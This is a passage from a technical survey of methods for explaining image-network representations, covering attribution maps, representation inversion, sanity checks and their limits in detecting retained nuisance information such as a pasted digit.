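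Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiment on *disentangled* autoencoders runs into the same difficulty. These networks are trained to encourage each unit to track a single property of the picture, such as the position or size of a shape. They trained 120 of them on handwritten digits and another 120 on simple shapes, varying the pressure towards disentanglement, and drew a separate map for each unit. If units that track different properties depended on different pixels, stronger pressure should have made their maps less alike. As the pressure grew, the correlation between maps fell only slightly for digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose for shapes (0.43). Both the position and the size of a square can be read from its edges, so two units can track different properties while depending on the same pixels.

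A pasted digit is an easy case for these maps because it occupies its own part of the image. If the primary task were to name a handwritten digit and the nuisance were its slant, a map could be bright on the strokes whether or not the representation had kept the slant.

### Size and content

In the two-unit network described earlier, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ after training, and x₂ is the nuisance. At x = (1, 1), the representation is (1, 0.6), so

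g(x̃) = 1 · x̃₁ + 0.6 · (0.2x̃₁ + 0.4x̃₂) = 1.12x̃₁ + 0.24x̃₂

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.12 and x₂ a score of 0.24. They add up to 1.36, the squared length of (1, 0.6). The nuisance gets 18 percent of the total, but this figure depends on details that have nothing to do with whether x₂ is present:

| Map at x = (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Share of x₂ |
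| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary output | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Perfect nuisance head | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Label-free, network as trained | 1.12 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Label-free, weights of z₂ divided by 10 | 1.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.2% |
| Label-free, weights of z₂ multiplied by 10 | 13 | 24 | 65% |
| Label-free, 10 added to z₂ | 3.12 | 4.24 | 58% |

In every row, a linear readout can recover x₂ without error, and the primary output does not depend on x₂. The share still ranges from 0.2 to 65 percent across the label-free maps, because it measures how much x₂ contributes to the length of the representation. A representation with a small share can therefore still contain the nuisance, and the network may not use the nuisance even when the share is large.

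The share also varies between inputs. At x = (2, −1), the second unit is zero, so it gets no weight in the inner product and x₂ gets a score of zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider it reasonable that inactive units contribute nothing, and it is reasonable for a map of what makes a representation large. But a zero can be as informative as any other value, and here the unit's zero value reveals that x₂ = −1.

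A partial remedy is to *whiten* the representation first, by subtracting its mean and rescaling its directions so that they all vary equally and independently. x₁ and x₂ would then score 1 each in all four label-free rows. But whitening also magnifies directions that vary very little, and in a large network many of these may hold nothing of interest. Information Dropout's maps avoid the scale problem differently. Their noise is proportional to the activation, so a unit ten times smaller with the same relative noise gets the same score.

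More recent work still attributes lengths and inner products. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) studies *self-supervised* networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, and draws Grad-CAM-style maps of the squared length of the representation. At x̃ = x, the gradient of ‖f(x̃)‖² is twice the gradient of g, so a purely gradient-based map of the squared length is the same as the label-free map up to scale. For a picture of a cat with a laptop, much of one very sparse network's map was on the background. The pictures with the most similar representations often contained laptops too, which supports the map, but this is evidence from only one picture.

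*HiLRP* (2026) attributes the cosine similarity between the representations of a picture and its mirror image. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the two lengths. Scaling a representation does not change it, so the contributions of the pixels would add up to zero. HiLRP gets around this by treating the lengths as constants, which leaves an inner product with the mirrored picture's representation in place of f(x). The resulting map shows which pixels support what the two representations have in common. (BiLRP, a related method, scores pairs of features, one from each of two pictures.)

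### Masking parts of the picture

A map can also come from hiding parts of the picture and watching the representation change. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, generate thousands of random masks, each of which darkens some regions and keeps others. For every mask m, they compute the cosine similarity s between the representations of the original and the masked picture. The score of pixel u is

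R(u) = average over masks of s(f(x), f(x · m)) · m(u)

where m(u) is 1 if the mask keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it, with intermediate values near the edges of regions. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay the same when the pixel is visible. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on image features that no neural network produced.

Even a pixel that the representation ignores gets a positive score, because other pixels keep the similarity up while it is visible. For the two-unit network at x = (1, 1), the four possible masks keep both inputs, either one, or neither. If the masks are equally likely and similarity to an all-zero representation counts as 0, x₁ scores 0.49 and x₂ scores 0.38. If x₂ had no effect on the representation, it would still score 0.25. Dividing the weights of z₂ by ten lowers the score of x₂ to 0.26, barely above that baseline. Cosine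 similarity corrects for the overall length of the representation, but a nuisance in a direction where the representation varies little is as hard to see as before.

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) also uses cosine similarity instead of Crabbé and van der Schaar's plain inner product. One reason is that many self-supervised networks are trained with it. Another is that alternatives such as the Gaussian kernel have settings that affect the map, with no principled way to choose them.

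Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per picture and state that this keeps the error of each score below 0.01 with 99 percent probability. But their formula gives an error bound of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and would require about 26,500 masks for 0.01. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual errors may well be smaller, but faint differences between pixels should be interpreted with some caution.

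They also estimate how much the similarity varies from mask to mask, and offer a version of the map that removes pixels where it varies a lot. In a picture with one bird in front and another in the background, this filter removed the background bird from the map. The filtered map is tidier, but someone looking for nuisances may be interested in what the filter removes.

Both tests in the evaluation also reward maps that concentrate on objects. For a supervised network, the brightest pixel in the RELAX map fell on an annotated object in 72.6 percent of pictures from the PASCAL VOC dataset, compared with 67.1 percent for a map that averages the gradients of all the units. In a user study, 13 people chose the best explanation for each of ten pictures, and RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes. If a representation had kept a lot of information about the background, an accurate map would do worse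 on these tests than a map that missed that information.

Masking the pasted 7 would not show whether a representation identifies the digit. Even if the representation would have been the same with a 2 in place of the 7, masking could change it by removing something that covers the ship or by adding a dark patch. Label-free importance has a similar limitation because it compares the picture with a baseline that contains no digit.

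### One map for each unit

A more direct approach treats every unit of the representation as an output, draws its map, and combines the maps. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, do this between any two layers of a convolutional network. For each unit of the later layer, they compute an attribution for every activation in the earlier one. They combine these attributions across channels at each location, then across units, and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

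They compare three ways of combining the values at a location. With the mean, positive and negative values can cancel. If four units respond with −1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is zero, just as it would be if none had responded. The averaged gradients that RELAX outperformed have this flaw, so beating them was not a very demanding test. The mean of the absolute values is zero only if every value is zero, but it tends to highlight most of the image. The variance gives sparser maps. It is 2/3 for the first four values but only 1/4 for 1, 1, 1 and 0, and it would be zero if all four values were equal, however large.

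Bertolini and colleagues recommend absolute values for finding features that the representation has not captured, and a combination of absolute values and variance for finding those that dominate it. For nuisances, absolute values alone are safer, since variance can hide a location that affects many units alike. None of the three rules removes the dependence on size. With plain gradients and absolute values, x₂'s share of the two-unit network's map falls from 25 percent to about 4 percent when the weights of z₂ are made ten times smaller.

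One score for how informative a representation is measures the difference between its map for a real picture and its map for random noise. When the layers of a ResNet-18 were re-randomised one at a time, the average score closely followed classification accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This is good evidence that the score tracks information about the primary task, but the experiment did not test whether it tracks nuisances. The score also depended on the attribution method. With Grad-CAM, it separated the trained network from an untrained one only in very deep layers.

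Combining maps is unnecessary if the representation has only a few coordinates. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains a neural network to imitate methods that place each data point on a two-dimensional chart, then attributes each coordinate separately, using integrated gradients or a similar method. The attributions explain the network, so they are only as good as its match to the original placement.

### Pictures that share a representation

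Instead of scoring pixels, one can hold the representation fixed and look for other pictures that produce it. Anything that differs freely among these pictures is something the representation does not determine. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x)‖² + λR(x̃)

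The first term pulls the new picture's representation towards the original's. The second is a *prior*, a penalty on pictures that look unnatural, which here discourages extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Different starting noise leads to different pictures.

"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" reconstructs images from every layer of a network much like AlexNet. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were photographically faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers showed recognisable parts of the object in new arrangements. The reconstruction of a flamingo picture from the last layer's 1,000 class scores showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and scales. The class scores therefore seem to retain little information about the number and position of the birds.

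"Largely" is needed because the representations of the original and the reconstruction never match perfectly. At the last layer, they differed by 8.5 percent of the typical distance between two pictures. In the two-unit network, an error of 0.1 in z₂ changes the reconstructed x₂ by 0.25 if z₁ is exact. If z₂'s weights were ten times smaller, the same error would change x₂ by 2.5, which is more than its usual range on either side of zero. The reconstructions would then vary widely in x₂, even though the representation determines it. So variation among reconstructions can also mean that the property changes the representation only slightly.

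Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network. They trained a second network to predict the picture from the representation, with squared error as the loss. The best possible prediction under this loss is the average of all the natural pictures that could have produced the representation:

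x̂(z) = E[x | z]

A trained decoder sharply reconstructs the properties that z determines and blurs the rest. Its reconstructions were blurrier than Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but even from the last layer they kept the colours and rough positions of objects, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's lost. Their method accepts any picture that fits the representation closely enough, while a trained decoder learns to use even faint signals, so the decoder better reveals what the representation contains.

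Dosovitskiy and Brox tested colour directly by recolouring a photograph of a red apple green and blue. The decoder recovered the colour from the 1,000 class scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, so most of the information was in the small scores of the unlikely classes. Colour is not a strict nuisance here, because it helps to classify many objects, but the result shows that a network's final output can retain much more than the predicted class.

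They also found that, in the first fully connected layer, replacing every non-zero activation with the same value hardly changed the reconstruction, so nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were on. They saw this in a network trained for classification with ordinary dropout, but not in autoencoders. The result is a reason to distrust maps that weight units by the size of their activations. Multiplicative noise also preserves which units are on.

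Dosovitskiy and Brox estimated how much information classification training had discarded by training the AlexNet weights for reconstruction too. Reconstruction errors from the higher layers fell sharply, so the architecture could have retained much more of the image than it did after training for classification.

This kind of decoder returns one average picture. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) instead used a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They trained it to take a representation as an extra input, so repeated runs give different sharp pictures for the same representation. They treat whatever stays the same across these pictures as encoded and the rest as lost.

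Self-supervised training typically trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture alike, for example copies with different crops or colours. The training objective is applied to the output of a *projector*, a small network on top of the main one (the *backbone*), and engineers usually discard the projector afterwards. Bordes and colleagues found that the backbone retains information about the alterations, although many researchers had assumed it must ignore them. Pictures generated from the backbone's representation kept the pose and size of the animal in the original, and followed changes in scale, in the background's colours and from colour to greyscale. Pictures generated from the projector's representation varied much more and did not follow the changes in colour.

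So training had removed much of the nuisance information from the layer where it applied the reward, while the layers below kept it. Consistent with the pictures, linear readouts identified the class of an ImageNet photograph 69 to 75 percent of the time from the backbone and 61 to 65 percent from the projector. The layers before Drop-Bottleneck's gate may also have kept nuisance information.

### What the generator supplies

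A reconstruction combines what the representation contains with what the decoder has learned about pictures in general. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG and SIFT, two older sets of hand-designed image features, computed from greyscale pictures. These features do not measure colour, yet the reconstructions often had blue skies and green grass because the decoder inferred colour from the content. Sometimes it left an area grey or gave it the wrong colour.

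Those features do carry some statistical information about colour, because the shape of grass makes green more likely. But they cannot distinguish ordinary grass from grass that someone has painted red. The recoloured apple is better evidence because a decoder guessing from shape alone would hardly choose blue, so the blue must have come from the class scores.

The same reasoning makes a randomly pasted digit a good test for generators. A generator trained on Occluded CIFAR would learn that every picture has a digit on it, so it would draw one even if the representation contained no trace of the digit, but it could not reliably draw the correct one. If nearly all the samples for a ship with a 7 showed a 7, and the same was true for other digits, the representation would have to contain the digit's identity. This test would not require training a digit classifier, but someone would have to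 look at the samples and notice the digits.

A weak prior involves less guesswork but makes the results harder to interpret. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened their prior, the new images still matched the representation closely but barely resembled natural images. Evidently, many meaningless patterns share a representation with a given photograph, and a stronger prior excludes them from the results.

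A generator can also produce pictures whose representations don't match the one it was given. To check theirs, Bordes and colleagues computed the representations of the generated pictures and ranked 50,000 real pictures by how close they were to each one. For most of the self-supervised networks, the original almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00 to 1.16. For the supervised network, its average rank was 5.65. This weakens their conclusion that supervised representations keep less about the background and style than self-supervised ones, since some of the extra variation in the samples may come from the generator failing to match the representation. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell how much, because supervised training also draws pictures of the same class together, so even a small error can leave several other pictures closer than the original.

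## Testing the maps where the right answer is known

A randomly pasted digit is a good test for a generator because the experimenter knows which digit belongs in the picture. Experimenters can test attribution maps similarly, by building a network or dataset so that they know in advance which parts of a picture an output can depend on. Most of these experiments map a network's primary output, so applying their results to a combined map like the one for Occluded CIFAR takes some further reasoning.

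### Brightness where the output cannot depend on the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG16, a standard image network, so that its classifier ignores the bottom of the picture. The last convolutional layer is a 14×14 grid with 256 channels, and they fixed at zero every weight that connects the lower nine rows of this grid to the rest of the network. Each cell in the top five rows draws on a wide area of the picture, so these rows still respond to pixels some way down, and only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24 percent of the picture, cannot influence the output. After training on ImageNet, the network still classified 66.5 percent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without the modification.

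Grad-CAM can still be bright in this dead zone, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. Suppose a channel responds to fur, with an activation of 2 over a dog at the top and 3 over another dog in the dead zone at the bottom. The derivative of the "dog" logit with respect to this channel is 0.7 in each of the top five rows and zero in the other nine, so the channel's weight is the average, 0.7 × 5/14 = 0.25. Multiplying the activations by this weight gives 0.5 for the upper dog and 0.75 for the lower one. The lower dog is therefore brighter, even though deleting it would not change the logit.

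*HiResCAM*, which Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin proposed as a replacement, multiplies each activation by the derivative at its own position:

M(u) = max(0, Σₖ Aᵏ(u) · ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ(u))

The two dogs now get 1.4 and 0.

To measure the leak, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 composites from ImageNet photographs, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone. They also generated 100 pictures of two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other. The score is the map's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) inside the dead zone, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

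| Method | How it weights the activations | Composites | Generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | average derivative of each channel | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | relative fall in the logit when the channel is deleted | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | logit when the channel serves as a mask on the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern of activity across channels, ignoring the logits | 51.7 | 55.8 |
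| HiResCAM | derivative at each position | 0 | 0 |
| Equal brightness everywhere | none | 49.1 | 49.1 |

The last row is the square root of 54/224. It shows that Grad-CAM does favour the visible part, since a norm of 22.7 percent corresponds to only about 5 percent of the squared brightness. Ablation-CAM's weights measure how the logit actually changes when a channel is removed, yet it leaks about as much as Grad-CAM. The leakage therefore comes from using one weight for a whole channel, however accurate that weight is.

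HiResCAM has the opposite problem. When it enlarges the 14×14 grid, it places each cell's score on the patch directly under the cell rather than on the wider area the cell responds to. Its maps are therefore dark over the bottom 61 percent of the picture, although only 24 percent has no influence on the output. A digit in the middle of the picture could change the output without appearing in the map.

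The hidden dog does excite the convolutional layer, so if that layer is the representation z, then z contains information about the dead zone. In that case, Grad-CAM wrongly implies that the model uses this information, but may correctly show that it is present. If z is the fully connected layer after the block, the dead zone has no effect on z, and the map is wrong about both. Even for the convolutional layer, Grad-CAM does not reliably show what information is present, because it shows only what counts in favour of the chosen logit. Eigen-CAM comes closer to a map of the whole representation, and its high score is a failure only if someone presents the map as an explanation of the output.

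The Occluded CIFAR network also has a fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, so the same leak could affect the maps of its primary output and its nuisance head. Some of the brightness outside the digit may come from places the nuisance head does not use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score at any position is at least a positive constant times the norm of the image patch there. This holds in the ignored half too, so the map is bright on average wherever the image isn't black.

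The theorem is less damaging to Grad-CAM than it sounds, because a position can be positive on average and still be dark in about half of all maps. In this random network, the weighted sum of the channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero. But if the network has ten logits with independent random weights, all ten maps are dark at a given active position only about once in 1,024 draws, so the maximum over the ten maps is bright almost everywhere, including the hidden half.

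### Two copies of the same animal

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and attached a separate classification head to each. The logit for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to test whether attribution methods would wrongly credit it.

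They made 2,000 maps per method and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and one spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, since both activate the same channels. A map that divided its attribution equally between the two would score 0.5. Integrated gradients and input × gradient both scored close to 1 because the gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected photographs.

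Rao and colleagues note that a high score is necessary but not sufficient, because the test cannot check whether a map picks out the right pixels within the correct photograph. On an ordinary grid, where one network processes all four photographs together, integrated gradients at the input produced maps so noisy that positive pixel scores were nearly as likely outside the correct photograph as inside it. When applied to the last convolutional layer instead, integrated gradients located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues add that some apparent mistakes on ordinary grids may be correct. For example, when two photographs show similar breeds of dog, features of one can raise the logit for the other's class.

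Their trap suggests that Grad-CAM could also mislead when applied to a nuisance head. A head that detects a pasted 1 may rely on a channel for vertical strokes, and Grad-CAM could then highlight a ship's mast too, even if the head gives that channel no weight at the mast's position. Another digit's logit might cause the same error with curved strokes and portholes. Taking the maximum over the ten maps would keep all of these errors, while the correct digit's map alone would contain only its own. HiResCAM would remove this kind of error because it multiplies each activation by its own derivative before summing over channels.

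Some methods credit irrelevant parts of an image even when the gradient there is zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes an output's score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Rao and colleagues added a layer in which signals from the disconnected photographs cancelled exactly, leaving every output unchanged. One common rule counts only positive contributions, so it left out the negative ones that cancelled them and assigned nearly all the credit to photographs that could not affect the output.

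### Maps of networks with random weights

A map can also look convincing because it shows the picture, even though it hardly depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

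Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, hardly changed either. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

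With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so a white digit on a black background tends to appear in the map even when the gradients are random.

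This result affects how to combine such maps. Summing absolute values over many outputs, or taking their maximum, discards the signs, which were the part that depended most clearly on what the network had learned. The result also makes a dark area over visible strokes, like the dark half in Mohamud and Brink's maps, harder to dismiss than a bright one.

However, a map of retained information is not always wrong if it stays the same when the weights are randomised. Hermann and Lampinen found that linear readouts could identify colour perfectly from some untrained networks. A map meant to show what is present in the whole representation should show colour in such a network. Adebayo and colleagues note that random networks can have useful representations, and that a map which ignores the learned weights may still reflect the architecture. With a nuisance head, the experimenter can separate the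 cases where an unchanged map is wrong from those where it is not by randomising either the head or the extractor. Randomising only the head should destroy a map of what the head uses. If the extractor is random but the experimenter trains a new head on it, the map may correctly highlight the digit again.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends guided backpropagation by arguing that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compares a network trained to identify the digit, another trained to identify the shape, and a third with random weights. For the trained networks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and neither method gave similar maps for the random network. The digit is a nuisance for the shape network, so a natural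 extension of the test would be to train a digit readout on that network.

Researchers still use the original test, although Grad-CAM passes it while highlighting parts of a picture that cannot affect the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the maps of a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps from before and after randomising the weights. This result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the maps show what the model relies on.

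### Responses to features that are not there

Gradient maps can be bright over an uninformative part of a picture because something informative could have appeared there. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stacked two blocks in each picture. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both labels. The digit was at the top in half the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

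Their networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They call this effect *feature leakage*, meaning that the map for one picture also highlights places where informative features appear in other pictures.

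They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. Each input has d blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. In the limit of infinite width, there is a classifier that separates the two labels by the largest possible margin and whose gradient has the same magnitude in every block that could hold the signal and is zero in the rest. If training converges, it tends towards a classifier with this margin. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on inputs with ten blocks of one number each. The gradient was equally large in all five blocks that could hold the signal, regardless of which one did.

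Whether this makes the gradient wrong is debatable. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, and the output of a network that checks both blocks for digits may well change if strokes start to appear in the empty one. But it is a mistake to conclude from the gradient that the square pattern itself influenced the prediction.

The same could happen with a nuisance head if the digit's position varies between pictures. Its gradient maps might highlight everywhere a digit could appear, and if the maps for all ten logits did so equally, no way of combining the gradients' magnitudes would single out the real digit. Mohamud and Brink avoided this by keeping each digit in its own half of the picture. A gradient map of the whole representation could have the same problem, since it combines the responses of units that detect features in many places.

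On ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the correct map, Shah and colleagues ranked each picture's pixels by gradient. They then trained one new network on the highest-ranked pixels and another on the lowest-ranked. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the networks received less than 40 percent of each picture. But the highest-ranked pixels did better for simpler networks trained on house numbers.

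Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs had much better gradient maps, both on photographs and on the two-block pictures. This may help someone who can choose how to train the network, but it is less useful for finding out what an existing network retained, because training differently may also change which nuisances the representation keeps.

### When a zero score does not mean zero effect

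Integrated gradients compares the picture with a baseline rather than measuring only the effect of a small change, so its scores can differ from that effect. For f(x) = |x − 1|, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output is 1 at both points, so x gets a score of zero even though raising it slightly raises the output. In the earlier example, 1 − max(1 − x, 0), x gets a score of 1 even though changing it slightly has no effect.

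Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such cases are unavoidable for any method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

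The proof shows that a flexible enough family of networks contains one that combines any chosen behaviour near the input, such as a flat or rising output, with any chosen score. One can build this network by keeping the function the same near the input and changing it elsewhere until the total change from the baseline matches the score. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell a network that responds to a feature from one that ignores it. A test that detects a response at least 80 percent of the time for every network that responds to the feature must also wrongly report one at least 80 percent of the time for some network that ignores it.

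This is a worst-case result, and real training may not produce networks like those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10 percent of its range. On tabular data, plain gradients sometimes predicted this better than integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The image test was severe because each feature was a single pixel, whereas a pasted digit covers many pixels that change together.

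The theorem applies to integrated gradients for a primary logit, for a nuisance head, or for Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product of representations. It also covers networks with several outputs, so combining ten complete and linear maps by a maximum or any other rule does not get around it without further knowledge of the network. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM scores need not add up to the change in output. It also does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can reliably detect responses to sufficiently small changes.

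Defenders of integrated gradients can fairly reply that the method is meant to divide the change in the network's output from the baseline among the input features, not to predict the effect of editing a feature. The theorem matters when someone wants to know that effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the edit and running the network on many edited inputs.

### Comparing the maps of two networks

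Kim and colleagues compared the digit maps of two networks and attributed the difference to Drop-Bottleneck. Such a comparison is easier to judge when the experimenter knows how the networks differ. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks on pictures where a small hospital tag marked one class, and others on pictures without the tag. They classed a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85 percent of the time, and as ignoring the tag if this happened at most 10 percent of the time.

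They compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that was bright only on the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Gradient, tag used | Gradient, tag ignored | Integrated gradients, tag used | Integrated gradients, tag ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
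| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag. A bright nuisance in a map of the primary output is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. However, "ignored" means only that the tag did not change the final prediction. The tag may still have shifted the logits slightly, in which case a faint patch would be correct, and the similarity scores may not show how faint it was.

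The maps were even less helpful to people who did not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw *SmoothGrad* maps, which average the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave a median rating of 3 to classifiers that relied on a spurious signal, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. The only group that clearly rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2, had both a warning and a tool for testing whether a named concept affects the output. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew about it.

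*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown signals, and evaluates them by comparing explanations from networks with and without a spurious correlation. This requires a network without the correlation, which an engineer investigating an unknown nuisance may not have.

Two maps can also differ simply because training is random. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks in the same way but from different starting weights and with different random batches. They divided the norm of the average map by the norm of its standard deviation across networks, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio. Below 1, the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common. These are some of the ratios, including those for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes:

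| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet-18, Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 2.36 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method and the only one whose ratio exceeded 1, but its ratio fell below 1 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. That combination is the closest in the table to Kim and colleagues' plain convolutional network on small photographs. With 30 networks, pure noise centred on zero would give a ratio of about 0.18, so SHAP's lowest ratio is barely better than noise.

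Woerl and colleagues stress that variation does not make any single map wrong. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, and each map may correctly describe its own network. The variation is a problem for general claims, such as the claim that ordinary training retains a digit and Drop-Bottleneck removes it. Averaging maps over n networks improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so raising it from 0.82 to 3 would take about 14 networks. Fixing the starting weights helps less, because the random batches still differ. In one experiment, it raised the ratio for plain gradients from 0.69 to 0.83.

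Taking the maximum over many outputs can make noise look stable. Suppose each logit's map is pure Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, and negative values are set to zero, as in Grad-CAM. Clipping gives every pixel a positive average, so even a single map has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.68. The maximum of ten independent maps has a ratio of 2.6, higher than any in the table, because it is reliably bright everywhere, regardless of where the digit is. Subtracting each map's average brightness before comparing networks removes this false stability.

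### Checks for a combined map

None of these studies tested a map that combines the outputs of a nuisance head. The following checks are inferences from their results and use the pasted digit as the example. Each check should keep the ten maps on a common scale and subtract the average logit first, so that weights shared by all ten logits cannot produce high values in the map.

1. Randomise the extractor's weights, train a new digit head on the untrained representation, and draw its map. If the digit is just as bright as before, the map is no evidence that training put it there or preserved it. The readouts' accuracies help interpret the result. If the digit is much easier to read from one extractor but the two maps look alike, the map is not tracking readability.

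2. Train a digit head on shuffled digit labels, leaving the extractor frozen. Adebayo and colleagues' networks could memorise shuffled labels because all their weights were free to change. A linear head on 128 features cannot memorise tens of thousands of pictures, so it should give every digit a probability of about one in ten, and its map should be nearly dark.

3. Move the digit, replace it with another, and delete it. The bright area should follow the digit and fade when the digit is gone. If it stays where it was, the map may be showing the object, or places where digits often appear. The head's logits should be recorded as well, because a map can follow the digit on the page even if the head barely responds to it. For a claim about use, the object logits are the ones to compare before and after each change.

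4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. For a claim about one extractor, it is enough to retrain the nuisance head, since the extractor is the thing under study. A claim about a training method such as Drop-Bottleneck requires new extractors too. For each map, the share of brightness that falls on the digit can be compared with the digit's share of the picture's area, which is what a uniformly bright map would score.

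## Experiments that remove the retained information

Editing a photograph of a face so that only the person's age changes is much harder than swapping one pasted digit for another. To find out whether a network uses a property like age, researchers therefore often remove that property from the representation and compare the network's outputs before and after.

If removing a property makes the output worse, and nothing else was removed with it, the network was using that property. Readouts and maps cannot show this. Removal also helps to interpret readouts that fail. Most removal methods stop once some kind of readout does no better than guessing, and a stronger readout can then test whether the information is gone.

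### Attributes outside the task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, say that a network *overlearns* when it is trained for a simple task but also encodes attributes that are not part of that task. To study how much networks overlearn, they trained networks on seven datasets of faces, scenes, text and medical records, then trained a small neural network to predict a second attribute from the last fully connected layer.

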